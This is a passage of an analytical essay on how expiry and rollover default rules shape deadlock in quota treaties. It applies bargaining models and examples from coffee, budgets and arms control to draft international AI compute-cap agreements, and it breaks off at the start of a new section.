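The krill commission stayed deadlocked because each side could tolerate what it had without an agreement. In a quota negotiation, the default rule largely determines the payoffs the parties receive if talks fail, which economists call the disagreement point. The rule therefore affects both the terms on which the parties settle and the damage if they don't.

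### A worked example

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties with equal bargaining power. He listed a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, for example that it wastes nothing and treats identical parties identically. He then proved that only one rule meets them all, which is to maximise the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If the parties can divide a fixed total however they like, that product is largest when their gains are equal. Each party then gets:

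disagreement payoff + ½ × (total from agreeing − sum of both disagreement payoffs)

In this invented example, A and B are the only parties to a quota treaty, and new quotas would be worth 100 to them in total. If the quotas lapse, both states start an expensive build-up, which leaves A with 20 and B with 10. Under a rollover, they keep their old quotas, which are out of date but still worth 57 to A and 38 to B. A tightening rollover that has cut every quota by 10 per cent gives each state a tenth less than a plain rollover.

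| Default | If talks fail (A, B) | Joint gain from agreeing | Settlement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 20, 10 | 70 | 55, 45 |
| Rollover | 57, 38 | 5 | 59.5, 40.5 |
| Rollover tightened by 10 per cent | 51.3, 34.2 | 14.5 | 58.55, 41.45 |

The default changes the settlement by only a few points. It matters much more if the talks fail, because the parties then lose the whole joint gain, which is 70 under a lapse, 5 under a rollover and 14.5 under the tightened rollover.

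The expected loss is this amount multiplied by the chance of failure. A lapse therefore has a lower expected loss than a rollover only if it makes failure more than 14 times less likely. If talks under a rollover failed half the time, talks under a lapse would have to fail less than 3.6 per cent of the time. For the tightened rollover to have a lower expected loss than a plain rollover, it only has to make failure 2.9 times less likely.

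B might still want the lapse, because it gets 45 from a settlement under a lapse and only 40.5 under a rollover. If talks under a rollover fail half the time, B does better on average with a lapse as long as talks under the lapse fail less than about 16 per cent of the time. At a failure rate of 10 per cent under the lapse, B would gain from it, but A would lose more than B gained. A government that asks for a hard deadline may therefore benefit from it even though it leaves the parties worse off together.

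The figures for the tightened rollover are based on the assumption that a state which loses a tenth of its quota loses a tenth of its payoff. This is reasonable for coffee. But if the parties want a limit mainly to restrain each other, as with warships, cutting every state's quota may reduce their payoffs very little, and tightening would then put little pressure on anyone.

### When one side does better by leaving

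The rollover payoffs also assume that both states stay in the treaty. If B can withdraw, it will compare the 38 it gets in a deadlock with what it would get outside. At first it would get only 10 outside, the same as under a lapse, because its withdrawal would free A as well. But if B's industry grows until B could expect 45 from an unrestricted build-up, while A could still expect 20, B would rather leave than wait.

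A can keep B in by offering at least 45. A would then have up to 55, which is less than the 57 it gets under the rollover but much better than the 20 it would get if B left. A deal is therefore still possible, but A may not make the offer in time, either because it thinks B is bluffing or because its legislature refuses to give up a quota that is still legally in force. If B's payoff outside rose above 80, the two states would together do better without a treaty, and no division of 100 could satisfy both.

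If B could get 39 outside the regime, it would accept the settlement of 40.5 that Nash's rule gives under a rollover, but it would not stay through a long deadlock at 38. Tightening lowers the outside payoff above which B leaves to 34.2 after a first cut of 10 per cent, and to 30.4 after a second cut of the same size. A penalty meant to speed up the talks can therefore drive out the party that most wants new quotas.

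Members lose much more by leaving some regimes than others. China would have lost its votes by leaving the IMF, whereas the UAE could pump as much oil as it liked once it left OPEC+.

### A bad fallback helps whoever writes the proposal

Nash's solution treats the parties as equals, but often one of them writes the text and the others can only accept or reject it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal studied this situation in local referendums on public spending. In their model, an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and wants it to be as large as possible. Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level. There is one vote, and the official knows what everyone wants. If a majority votes no, spending goes to a level fixed by law, called the reversion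 point.

The worse the reversion point is for the voters, the more the official can extract. Suppose the decisive voter would like to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the reversion point is 80, that voter will accept anything up to 120. If it is 40, the voter will accept up to 160, and if it is zero, up to 200. When the reversion point is at or above what the decisive voter wants, the official can't get any increase. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that sunset laws, which end programmes unless legislators renew them, could strengthen the agencies they are meant to control, because legislators who could not accept the complete loss of a programme would have to approve whatever the agency proposed.

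A later change to Oregon's default tested this. Until 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget fell back on an amount unrelated to its current costs, often zero or near zero. From 1987 to 1990, it could fall back on at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. This is one of the few cases in which a government replaced something like a lapse with a rollover and left the rest of the procedure much the same.

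The same effect appears in the example of A and B if A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Under a lapse, A can offer B just over 10 and keep nearly 90. Under a rollover, A has to offer B at least 38. A rollover protects the weaker party from a bad text as well as from a failed negotiation. Real treaty talks are less one-sided than an Oregon referendum, since states can make counter-proposals and each can usually refuse to join. But a great power that controls the draft still has a reason to prefer a default that the other states fear.

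### Defaults that last through many rounds

If quotas roll over, the result of each negotiation becomes the default for the next. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan's *Mandatory versus discretionary spending* models this with two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to themselves. With discretionary spending, the public good gets nothing in any period without an agreement. With mandatory spending, it keeps the previous amount until the parties change it. Mandatory spending leads to more of the public good. At the outset, both parties also expect to do better under it if they are patient, power changes hands often, and they value the public good to a similar degree.

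A rollover works as insurance under these conditions. A party that may soon lose the initiative has a reason to agree on a good default now, because it will need the protection later. A state that expects to dominate every round doesn't need that protection and will be less willing to make concessions for it.

*Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, a later paper by Bowen, Chen and colleagues, weakens the case for a plain rollover. It found that relying only on discretionary or only on mandatory spending typically produces inefficient results over time. A default that never changes gets worse as circumstances change, and the party it favours can block a correction. The paper's remedies include end dates for some programmes and defaults that vary with circumstances. The Kyoto surplus, which a rollover would have enlarged, shows why this could matter for quotas.

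### What states build before the talks

A default also affects what states do in the years before renegotiation. *Climate contracts* (Harstad 2012) models countries that pollute, invest in cleaner technology and sign agreements with each other. The key assumption in the lecture slides *Dynamic Climate Change Games* (Harstad 2019) is that countries can agree on quotas but not on everything that matters, such as investments. Countries then invest too little when an agreement is short or about to expire. Once a country's investment has made it cheaper to cut emissions, the others will ask it to cut more, so it loses part of the benefit.

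In another invented example, B can spend 10 on technology that would save it 16 when it has to meet a quota. If the old quotas are about to lapse, the technology has no value to B without a new agreement, so it adds 16 to the joint gain from agreeing. Under Nash's rule, B gets half of that, or 8, so it doesn't invest. If the old quotas roll over, B has to meet a quota whether or not the talks succeed. The technology then adds 16 to B's disagreement payoff, and B keeps all of it, so it invests.

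Harstad concluded that a renegotiable agreement gives the parties the best possible result, even though it doesn't cover investment. He told the trade site PVBuzz that climate commitments should ideally never expire but that countries should renegotiate them often, as they do with trade agreements. The argument depends on a demanding default, because quotas as loose as Ukraine's under Kyoto would not have encouraged anyone to invest. It also assumes that countries keep to the old quotas while they bargain over new ones, and a government that is ready to cheat or leave can't be expected to do that.

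A state can instead invest in the capacity to exceed its limits. If A expects a lapse and builds spare factories that raise its lapse payoff from 20 to 30, its share of the settlement rises from 55 to 60. A would therefore spend up to 5 on factories that it won't need if the talks succeed. B has the same incentive, so both may prepare for the race they are trying to prevent. Under a rollover, the factories improve A's position only if A can credibly threaten to leave or cheat.

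### Why lasting deals take longer to strike

Nash's solution can't explain deadlock because the parties always agree in it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explained deadlock as a war of attrition between two states that can choose between only two deals and prefer different ones. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one gives in and accepts the deal the other prefers. After they agree, each could still gain in the short run by cheating, so the deal holds only if they can detect violations soon enough and value the future enough to fear retaliation.

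If the dispute doesn't end at once, the average wait in Fearon's model is:

(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x is what the first state gets each year under the deal it prefers, and y is what it gets under the other deal, so x − y is the difference the states are bargaining over. The two c's are the states' yearly costs of having no agreement. The discount rate r is high when governments care little about the future. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, each state's cost is 5 and r is 10 per cent. The average wait for an agreement is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

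In Fearon's model, states don't cooperate at all while they bargain, so it is closest to a lapse. A rollover lowers the cost of waiting. If each state's cost fell from 5 to 0.5, the same formula would give an average wait of ten years. The formula adds the two costs, so a deadlock can last a long time even when the default doesn't clearly favour anyone, as with krill. If the old quotas already give one state the deal it wants, that state loses nothing by waiting and has no reason to concede, which was roughly the American position at the IMF.

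These figures exaggerate the delay in some ways. Fearon's formula describes the slowest outcomes the model allows, and real negotiators can offer compromises between the two deals. He notes that these offers may shorten a standoff, though states may still hold out to prove that they can wait. But complexity and domestic politics also cause delays that the model leaves out.

In the model, states also hold out longer when they care more about the future or expect the agreement to last longer, because both make a better deal worth more. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of international agreements. Negotiations took twice as long for agreements without an end date as for those that had one or were short-term for other reasons. Part of the difference could arise because negotiators choose end dates for subjects that are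 easier to settle. Even so, the result suggests that a rollover default can delay the first agreement, because a state that expects the first quotas to continue through every future deadlock has good reason to fight over them from the beginning.

### How common end dates and exits are

Most treaties have an end date. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos compiled a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. According to her *(Re)discovering the continent*, just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones have a fixed term. Across the whole sample, 70 per cent have a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a party set aside a duty in difficult circumstances without leaving the treaty. Some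 form of flexibility is included in 96 per cent.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains end dates as insurance. Governments may refuse to sign an agreement if they expect later events to change what it is worth to them. Her model predicts more end dates where uncertainty is greater and governments are more risk-averse, and fewer where end dates are more burdensome. The data supported these predictions.

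In the 1962 negotiations for the first coffee agreement, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large quota shares, while African countries with fast-growing production wanted room to expand. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that this fight would have been intractable if the agreement had no end date. Because it had one, the African exporters could accept a small share for a few years, and they later got some of what they wanted. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one. Koremenos also thinks the United States would probably not have joined a permanent agreement.

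An end date also helped settle the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, and states without nuclear weapons wanted a limited term. They compromised on 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the parties made it permanent.

The sample contains only agreements that states concluded, so it can't show how many negotiations failed for lack of an end date. A count of end dates is also a poor guide to how states would behave in a deadlock, because many governments that sign a fixed-term agreement expect to sign another after it. Koremenos stresses that a series of short agreements can add up to lasting cooperation.

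### The case for letting limits lapse

Supporters of a lapse therefore have better arguments than the common belief that people work harder before a deadline. An end date makes the first agreement quicker to negotiate and may persuade some states to sign it, and a cap with a weak default may be better than no cap. When the end date comes, every party has to renegotiate, including those that the old quotas favour, whereas a rollover lets those parties ignore requests for change for years. In the worked example, the weaker state also gets a better settlement under a lapse.

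Most of the evidence on deadlines comes from public budgets, because legislatures have to agree on a budget every year or two and often fail. Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) studied late budgets in American states and found that lawmakers reach agreement more readily when failure hurts them more, politically and personally. *Government shutdowns are the worst kind of budgetary reversion except for all the rest*, on the political science site Good Authority, traces the idea to England. The Crown had to go back to Parliament every year when its authority to spend ran out, and Parliament could demand something in return.

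Automatic continuation can remove that leverage. CBPP, a Washington think tank, objected to a bill that would have kept US federal spending going whenever Congress and the president failed to agree. Its paper *An Automatic Continuing Resolution Is Not a Good Solution for Government Shutdowns* warns that a president could veto new budgets indefinitely without causing a shutdown. North Carolina has such a law, and in 2026 it had gone more than eight months without a new budget, according to ITR Foundation's *Are We Learning Shutdown Lessons Yet?*. The foundation, which supports these laws, considers this a success because public services continued. Someone who wanted a new budget would see it as more like the IMF's five-year delay.

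### Why deadlines often fail

A deadline forces a deal only if each side believes the other will let the deadline pass. Louk and Gamage (2015) argue that American budget talks have begun to fail regularly, and they recommend default budgets that keep the government running. The talks resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Making the crash worse gives each driver more reason to swerve, but also more reason to expect the other to swerve.

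The longest US government shutdown lasted 43 days in the autumn of 2025. CRFB's *Congress Could End Government Shutdown Drama Once and For All*, which supports automatic continuation, points out that Congress then faced another deadline on 30 January 2026. The penalty for failure was severe and well known, but it did not produce a budget on time. Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen found in *Late budgets* that 23 per cent of American state budgets between 1988 and 2007 were late, mainly because of changing economic conditions and divided government. Both lead the parties to want different things, which a deadline doesn't change.

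The timing of the deadline matters too. Simsek and Yildiz's *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* models negotiations in which bargaining power changes only with important events such as elections. If both sides are optimistic about the next election, they may put off a deal until it is over, because the winner's advantage will then last longer. An end date shortly before a presidential election would encourage them to wait. New START was extended in 2021 only after a new American president took office.

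Comparing treaties with budgets also understates the danger of a lapse. A closed office can reopen within days once legislators pass a budget, but governments that agree on new quotas just before the old ones expire still have to ratify them. The Kyoto countries took just over eight years to bring their second quotas into force. Even if the threat of a lapse pushes governments to agree, the lapse can therefore last for most of the next quota period.

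The argument that states sign temporary agreements more readily is harder to answer. Withdrawal clauses partly address it, because a government that can leave is not bound to its first quota forever. But Koremenos treats withdrawal clauses and end dates as solutions to different problems. Under a withdrawal clause, a state unhappy with its share has to threaten to leave, whereas an end date reopens the shares without any threat. Drafters could get some of the benefits of both expiry and continuity by giving the quotas an end date but letting them roll over for a limited time if talks run late. The longer the rollover can last, the harder states will fight over the first quotas.

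### Penalty defaults

A default can also be deliberately unwelcome. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named such rules penalty defaults in a 1989 article on contract law. They argued that the law should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term the parties would not want, to give them a reason to write their own. Lawyers had generally assumed that courts should supply whatever most parties would have wanted. Under American sales law, for example, a court will supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one, but it will usually not enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The parties can write down a quantity far more easily than a judge can work one out later.

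A penalty default can also make the better-informed party reveal what it knows. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case, a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering a broken shaft for replacement. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for lost profits it could not have foreseen. A miller who wants more protection therefore has to tell the carrier in advance how much is at stake.

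A tightening rollover uses the same idea, but the default is harder to avoid. Two merchants can avoid the rule on quantities by writing one number into their contract, while deadlocked states have already tried and failed to agree on numbers. The rollover also penalises all parties alike, including those that are not holding up the talks. A closer equivalent to *Hadley* would give a smaller default quota to any party that had not disclosed its current holdings. Each party could avoid that reduction on its own by disclosing them.

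In 2011 the US Congress tried using a default that both parties would want to avoid to force a budget deal. It gave a committee of twelve members until November to agree on savings of at least $1.2 trillion over ten years. If they failed, automatic cuts would follow, half from defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and half from other programmes, many of which Democrats wanted to protect. The committee failed, and the cuts began in March 2013. A common explanation is that enough members of each party disliked the cuts less than the compromise needed to avoid them. Congress later relaxed the cuts several times through smaller deals, but never reached the large one the threat was meant to produce.

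Senator Rob Portman's End Government Shutdowns Act, which Congress did not pass, would have been gentler, continuing spending at the previous year's level for 120 days and then cutting it by 1 per cent. A legislator who wants a smaller government might be happy to wait for such a cut. The Volcker Alliance's *Fuss Budgeting* suggests combining spending cuts with tax rises so that both parties dislike the result. It also suggests taking away legislators' pay for each day the budget is late, which would put the cost on the people who cause the delay.

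A quota treaty has fewer ways to do this, since it can't reduce a president's salary. Its drafters can vary the size of the cuts, when they start and which parties they affect, but they would have to ensure that no party whose consent is necessary comes to prefer the cuts to a deal. Congress could relax its penalty with an ordinary law, but under a treaty that requires unanimity, one state that likes the shrinking quotas can block any change. The others can then stop the cuts only by leaving or breaking the treaty.

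## What draft AI compute agreements say about expiry and deadlock

Most published proposals for a compute cap focus on what states may not do, and Finke notes that little attention has gone to how such an agreement would loosen or end. Three drafts cover duration, revision and withdrawal in enough detail for a reader to work out what would happen in a deadlock. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote a treaty text in 2023, and Scher and colleagues wrote one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. The third, by Finke, is a recommendation in a July 2026 workshop paper.

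| Draft | Duration | How the limits change | If the parties can't agree | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | no end date | yearly review, later an international agency | limits stay | 6 months' notice |
| Scher and colleagues | unlimited | technical body, or consensus of a council | limits stay | 12 months' notice and loss of chips |
| Finke | 5 years, plus 2 if the parties agree | in steps, on conditions still to be agreed | limits end | 4 months' notice |

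### A yearly review without a voting rule

Miotti and Wasil proposed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on AI systems, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP. The parties would review the ceiling at least once a year, because dangerous systems would need less compute over time. The text has no voting rule for these reviews and no amendment procedure. Under the general law of treaties, a new ceiling would probably bind only the states that accepted it, and the old one would remain in force for the rest.

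An international agency would later adjust the thresholds, and could lift the ceiling once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith to create this agency, so if those talks deadlocked, the ceiling would stay where it was.

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. This avoids a long wait like the Kyoto Protocol's, but it also means any two states could bring the treaty into force without the United States or China. A state could withdraw on six months' notice if it explained which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would keep its chips after leaving.

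### MIRI's draft: limits that roll over

MIRI's draft also has a rollover. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Under Article III, an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus, and without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted". The ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would therefore last until both governments agreed to change it. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength, because neither government could relax the limits under short-term pressure. The review conferences, held every three years, cannot change the limits, so a failed conference would have no legal effect.

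An amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees to it, and other parties may only make recommendations. This would avoid a delay like the eight years that Kyoto's members spent collecting acceptances, though the US Senate might hesitate to approve a treaty that the president could later amend with only China's agreement. The draft itself could still be slow to take effect, because none of the fifteen articles listed in MIRI's *Summary* deals with ratification, entry into force or provisional application.

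A Coalition Technical Body may adjust the thresholds without an amendment, subject to a veto by either council member. In an emergency, its Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change ends after thirty days unless the council approves it. On a literal reading, a government must object to stop an ordinary change but can end an emergency change by doing nothing. If the Director-General cut the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP because of a dangerous new training method and Beijing withheld its approval, the old ceiling would return on the thirty-first day.

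Article IV gives the government that wants a lower cap another way to impose one. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If Washington wanted a ceiling of 10^23 and Beijing did not, American inspectors could refuse every larger run, including those in China, and Chinese inspectors could retaliate against American runs. The runs may also use only methods on an approved list, and either government can veto additions to it. A dispute over the thresholds would therefore probably tighten the cap in practice, although the draft has no schedule for shrinking it. At worst, each government would block every run above 10^22 FLOP.

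Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued and the thresholds stayed fixed, after a little over four years an unmonitored run could produce abilities that took 10^24 FLOP at the start. The draft tries to slow this by restricting research into better algorithms, but they accept that some progress may be impossible to stop.

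The draft also prohibits superintelligence and activities that "materially advance" towards it. This could catch a dangerous training run too small to exceed an outdated threshold. But the two governments would have to agree on whether a particular activity materially advanced towards superintelligence, and even a detailed definition might not settle that. SALT II defined what counted as a new type of missile, but Washington and Moscow still disagreed about whether the SS-25 was one.

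### Inspections and money during a deadlock

Under MIRI's draft, routine monitoring would continue without any new decision. Owners must keep all but the smallest chip clusters in monitored facilities, and a facility must shut down if inspectors cannot verify how its chips are being used. This default gives operators good reason to cooperate, because they lose the use of their facility if verification fails.

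Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, are much easier to block. The council must approve them by consensus, so the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own sites. Each can also block a council decision on whether it has broken the agreement. Each government would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and the technical body's data, which the draft gives to both in full.

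Article XII also lets a party act alone if it has credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The party should first try measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort it may sabotage or bomb the facilities. The council reviews the action afterwards. A blocked inspection could therefore leave a government choosing between doing nothing and acting alone against another nuclear power.

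The council also adopts the technical body's budget and appoints its Director-General for a four-year term. If the council cannot agree, Article III neither continues the old budget nor keeps the Director-General in office. The limits could therefore roll over while the organisation that checks them runs out of money, and a vacancy in the Director-General's post would leave nobody to make emergency changes. Negotiators could fix both problems by adding a sentence for each.

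### Leaving MIRI's agreement

A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the council approves, or disable them permanently. Even after leaving, it could face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that these duties go beyond the withdrawal clauses they readily found in earlier treaties.

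On paper, this makes the rollover very hard to escape, because a state outside the agreement would have almost no computing power. But a great power that had decided to leave would probably not dismantle its data centres first. The paper concedes that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to build, and notes that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed. Japan's notice ended the Washington Naval Treaty for everyone, but China's departure would not end this agreement for the United States. If no other state had joined the council, however, the United States would be its only member and could presumably raise the limits by itself.

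The paper also mentions stronger devices, such as chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. With such chips, a deadlock over renewal would shut down computing power instead of freeing it. Each government could also turn off another's data centres during an unrelated dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology, finds that on-chip metering and hardware enforcement are not yet good enough for this use.

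Scher and colleagues sketch a staged route to their agreement, since they don't expect governments to adopt it all at once. Governments would begin with joint declarations, then add confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only afterwards negotiate limits. If those negotiations failed, the two countries would be left with voluntary transparency and no cap.

### Finke's five years, then two more

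Finke assumes a similar ceiling on training runs, with the NATO countries and China as members. The ceiling would rise in steps as the parties met agreed safety conditions. Nobody yet knows what those conditions should be, so the agreement would create an organisation to propose them within five years. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

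The recommendation has no separate rule for parties that agree on neither an extension nor a termination. Since the agreement "should end after 5 years", the limits would lapse. They would presumably also lapse after seven years if the extension had not produced an agreement. A government that wanted to train without limits could therefore bring this about by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that approval by only some members could be enough to move the agreement to its next phase. This would help if a small country held out, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the others decide without it.

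Finke gives several reasons for a time limit. Everyone can tell when a date has arrived, fixed terms have plenty of precedent, and a temporary agreement can keep limits in place while experts work on better conditions. Governments may also change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so they will want a plausible way out. A government without one is more likely to break the agreement, especially if, as Finke assumes, members cannot switch off each other's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

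Finke gives the most weight to whether the restrictions end when the danger has passed, and rates a fixed time limit low on this and an agreement with no end condition medium. A time limit scores better on verifiability and precedent, which Finke considers less important. The case for the five-year limit therefore depends on the new organisation producing conditions that the parties can accept. If it fails, the end date will have no connection to how dangerous AI is.

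Finke also concedes that developers who expected the agreement to end could use the remaining time to prepare. The parties might then have to tighten the limits, which would make them harder to enforce. The expiry date would also give companies and other interested groups an obvious time to lobby governments over renewal. Much of the preparation would be legal under a cap on single training runs. A company could build data centres, collect data and test its methods in small runs, then start the large run on the first day after expiry, much as Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937. A two-year extension would delay that run but also allow two more years of preparation.

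Finke bases the four months' notice for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months, so members would have time to leave and respond before the newcomer was ready. In a study Finke cites, about 28 per cent of 86 international agreements have shorter notice periods. If every country capable of frontier AI had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

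The same four months' notice would give the other members little protection if a leading AI country wanted to leave. It would already have its data centres, because a ceiling on single training runs does not require dismantling them. It could prepare during the notice period and begin a run above the ceiling as soon as its obligations ended.

### No national shares

None of the three drafts gives any country a share of a worldwide total. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of verification, compares eight proposals. Four would ban training runs above a limit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, depending on the proposal, and none of those four sets national quotas. The other four focus on verification and do not specify numerical limits. Scholefield and colleagues (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, likewise found that most proposals set a compute threshold for training and regulate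 the models above it.

No published proposal found so far both divides compute among states and has a rule for disputed shares. A uniform ceiling appeals to drafters because it avoids the arguments about ratios that broke up the naval conference of 1935. But anyone who preferred national quotas would have to write their own default rule, probably borrowing from the quota regimes for coffee, oil or the IMF.

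The MIRI draft also treats countries unequally. Only American and Chinese inspectors would have the power to approve training runs everywhere. Countries could keep using AI systems they trained before the agreement, so those that started with the best systems would keep an advantage. The draft limits this advantage by prohibiting more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing system.

### The case against signing anything

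The R Street Institute wants the United States to talk to China about AI without accepting enforceable limits. Its commentary cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, along with the naval treaties, as a warning. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, which the countries that complied did not expect. R Street argues that compliance with AI limits would be just as hard to check, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities and a lawful research programme looks the same as an unlawful one. It prefers crisis hotlines and voluntary norms, which would not hold American companies back if China cheated.

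This objection is strongest against a rollover with failing inspections, since a country that obeyed the law could remain bound for years while its rival cheated. It is weaker against a cap on training compute, because the MIRI draft relies on tracking chips, which are expensive and come from few factories, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. Scher and colleagues note that a site with more than 10,000 H100s has a large footprint, its own electrical substation and a heat signature that satellites can detect. They are less confident about detecting banned research, since a few scientists working on a new approach with ordinary hardware might escape notice. That is similar to the cheating that worries R Street.

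R Street also warns that other countries could catch up with the United States if it restrained its own companies. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for an enforced treaty that China would also sign. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who fear losing the race by slowing American development misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the supposed Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s, which did not exist. Vagle's argument may reassure Americans about slowing down, but it wouldn't help them detect a violation.

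A more practical objection is that China would not sign. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* points out that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the Council considers Beijing far less likely to accept constraints on AI development.

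The US and Chinese governments didn't show much interest when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for coordinated slowing, or "pacing", in September 2026. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and China's Foreign Ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended starting with smaller steps, such as finding a way to define urgent safety concerns and sharing AI research. If talks on those steps deadlocked, the countries would have no agreed limits to roll over.

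### Fear of a permanent freeze

A cap without an end date could outlast the danger it was meant to prevent. Finke warns that some groups may spend money to keep the restrictions in place even after AI has become safe and beneficial. Under the MIRI draft, a single council member could keep them in place by refusing to raise the cap. The economic loss could be large, since Finke expects unrestricted AI development to bring a substantial and sustained rise in economic growth.

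Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long the safety problems will take to solve. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, and that governments could end a long halt early if they later judged it safe. They suggest reasons for lifting the limits, including several years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to do what people intend). But these suggestions are not in the treaty articles, so they would not oblige a reluctant government to agree.

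The draft would make a long halt less burdensome by allowing people to keep using existing AI. The technical body could also approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. But either government could veto these exceptions, so they would be least dependable in a deadlock.

China may have a different reason to fear a freeze. Forlini reports that many there saw the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the US lead, which Finke puts at about seven months. A ceiling low enough to stop American companies' largest training runs would erode that lead, and Scher and colleagues list its loss among the drawbacks of their plan. A higher ceiling would erode it less, so China's attitude to a rollover would depend heavily on the level of the existing ceiling.

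### Making the fallback costly for China

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also think that Beijing will reject a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. An obvious way to throttle is to restrict trade, especially in advanced chips, which the United States already controls. The threat would work like a penalty default, but the United States would impose it from outside the treaty and aim it at one party.

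In the earlier example of A and B, a lapse left A with 20 and B with 10, and Nash's rule gave them 55 and 45 if they settled. If trade restrictions during a deadlock reduced B's payoff by another 10 and A's by 2, the settlement would move to 59 for A and 41 for B. Their combined loss from not agreeing would rise from 70 to 82. The threat of restrictions would help A get better terms, but a deadlock would hurt both more, and B might hold out to show that threats do not work.

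The United States would also have to make a credible promise to ease the restrictions if China signed, because China would gain little by signing if the United States was going to tighten chip controls anyway. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

Restrictions that succeeded in weakening China's AI industry might even prolong the deadlock. If they widened the American lead without doing much harm to the United States, they would put pressure on China to sign but give Washington less reason to accept limits on itself.

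## A compute cap run through a year of deadlock

No published draft divides chips among states, so the cap in this example is invented. Three parties, again called A, B and C, may together hold 10 million top-end AI chips. A may hold 55 per cent of them (5.5 million), B 30 per cent (3 million) and C 15 per cent (1.5 million), and each has filled its quota. The treaty limits how many chips a party holds but not what it trains on them. The division expires on 31 December. B wants 40 per cent, A and C refuse to give anything up, and the talks produce no agreement for the next twelve months.

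One top-end chip in the example does the work of 2.5 H100s. *Data Insights*, a series from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, which is about the same ratio. The treaty counts faster chips more heavily, so a party can't get around its quota by upgrading.

The cap equals 25 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the world's capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year. Governments that adopted this cap today would have to scrap about half their chips. The example starts after they have done so. It also divides compute more evenly among countries than it is divided now. About 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United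 States and 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Chips, buildings and training time

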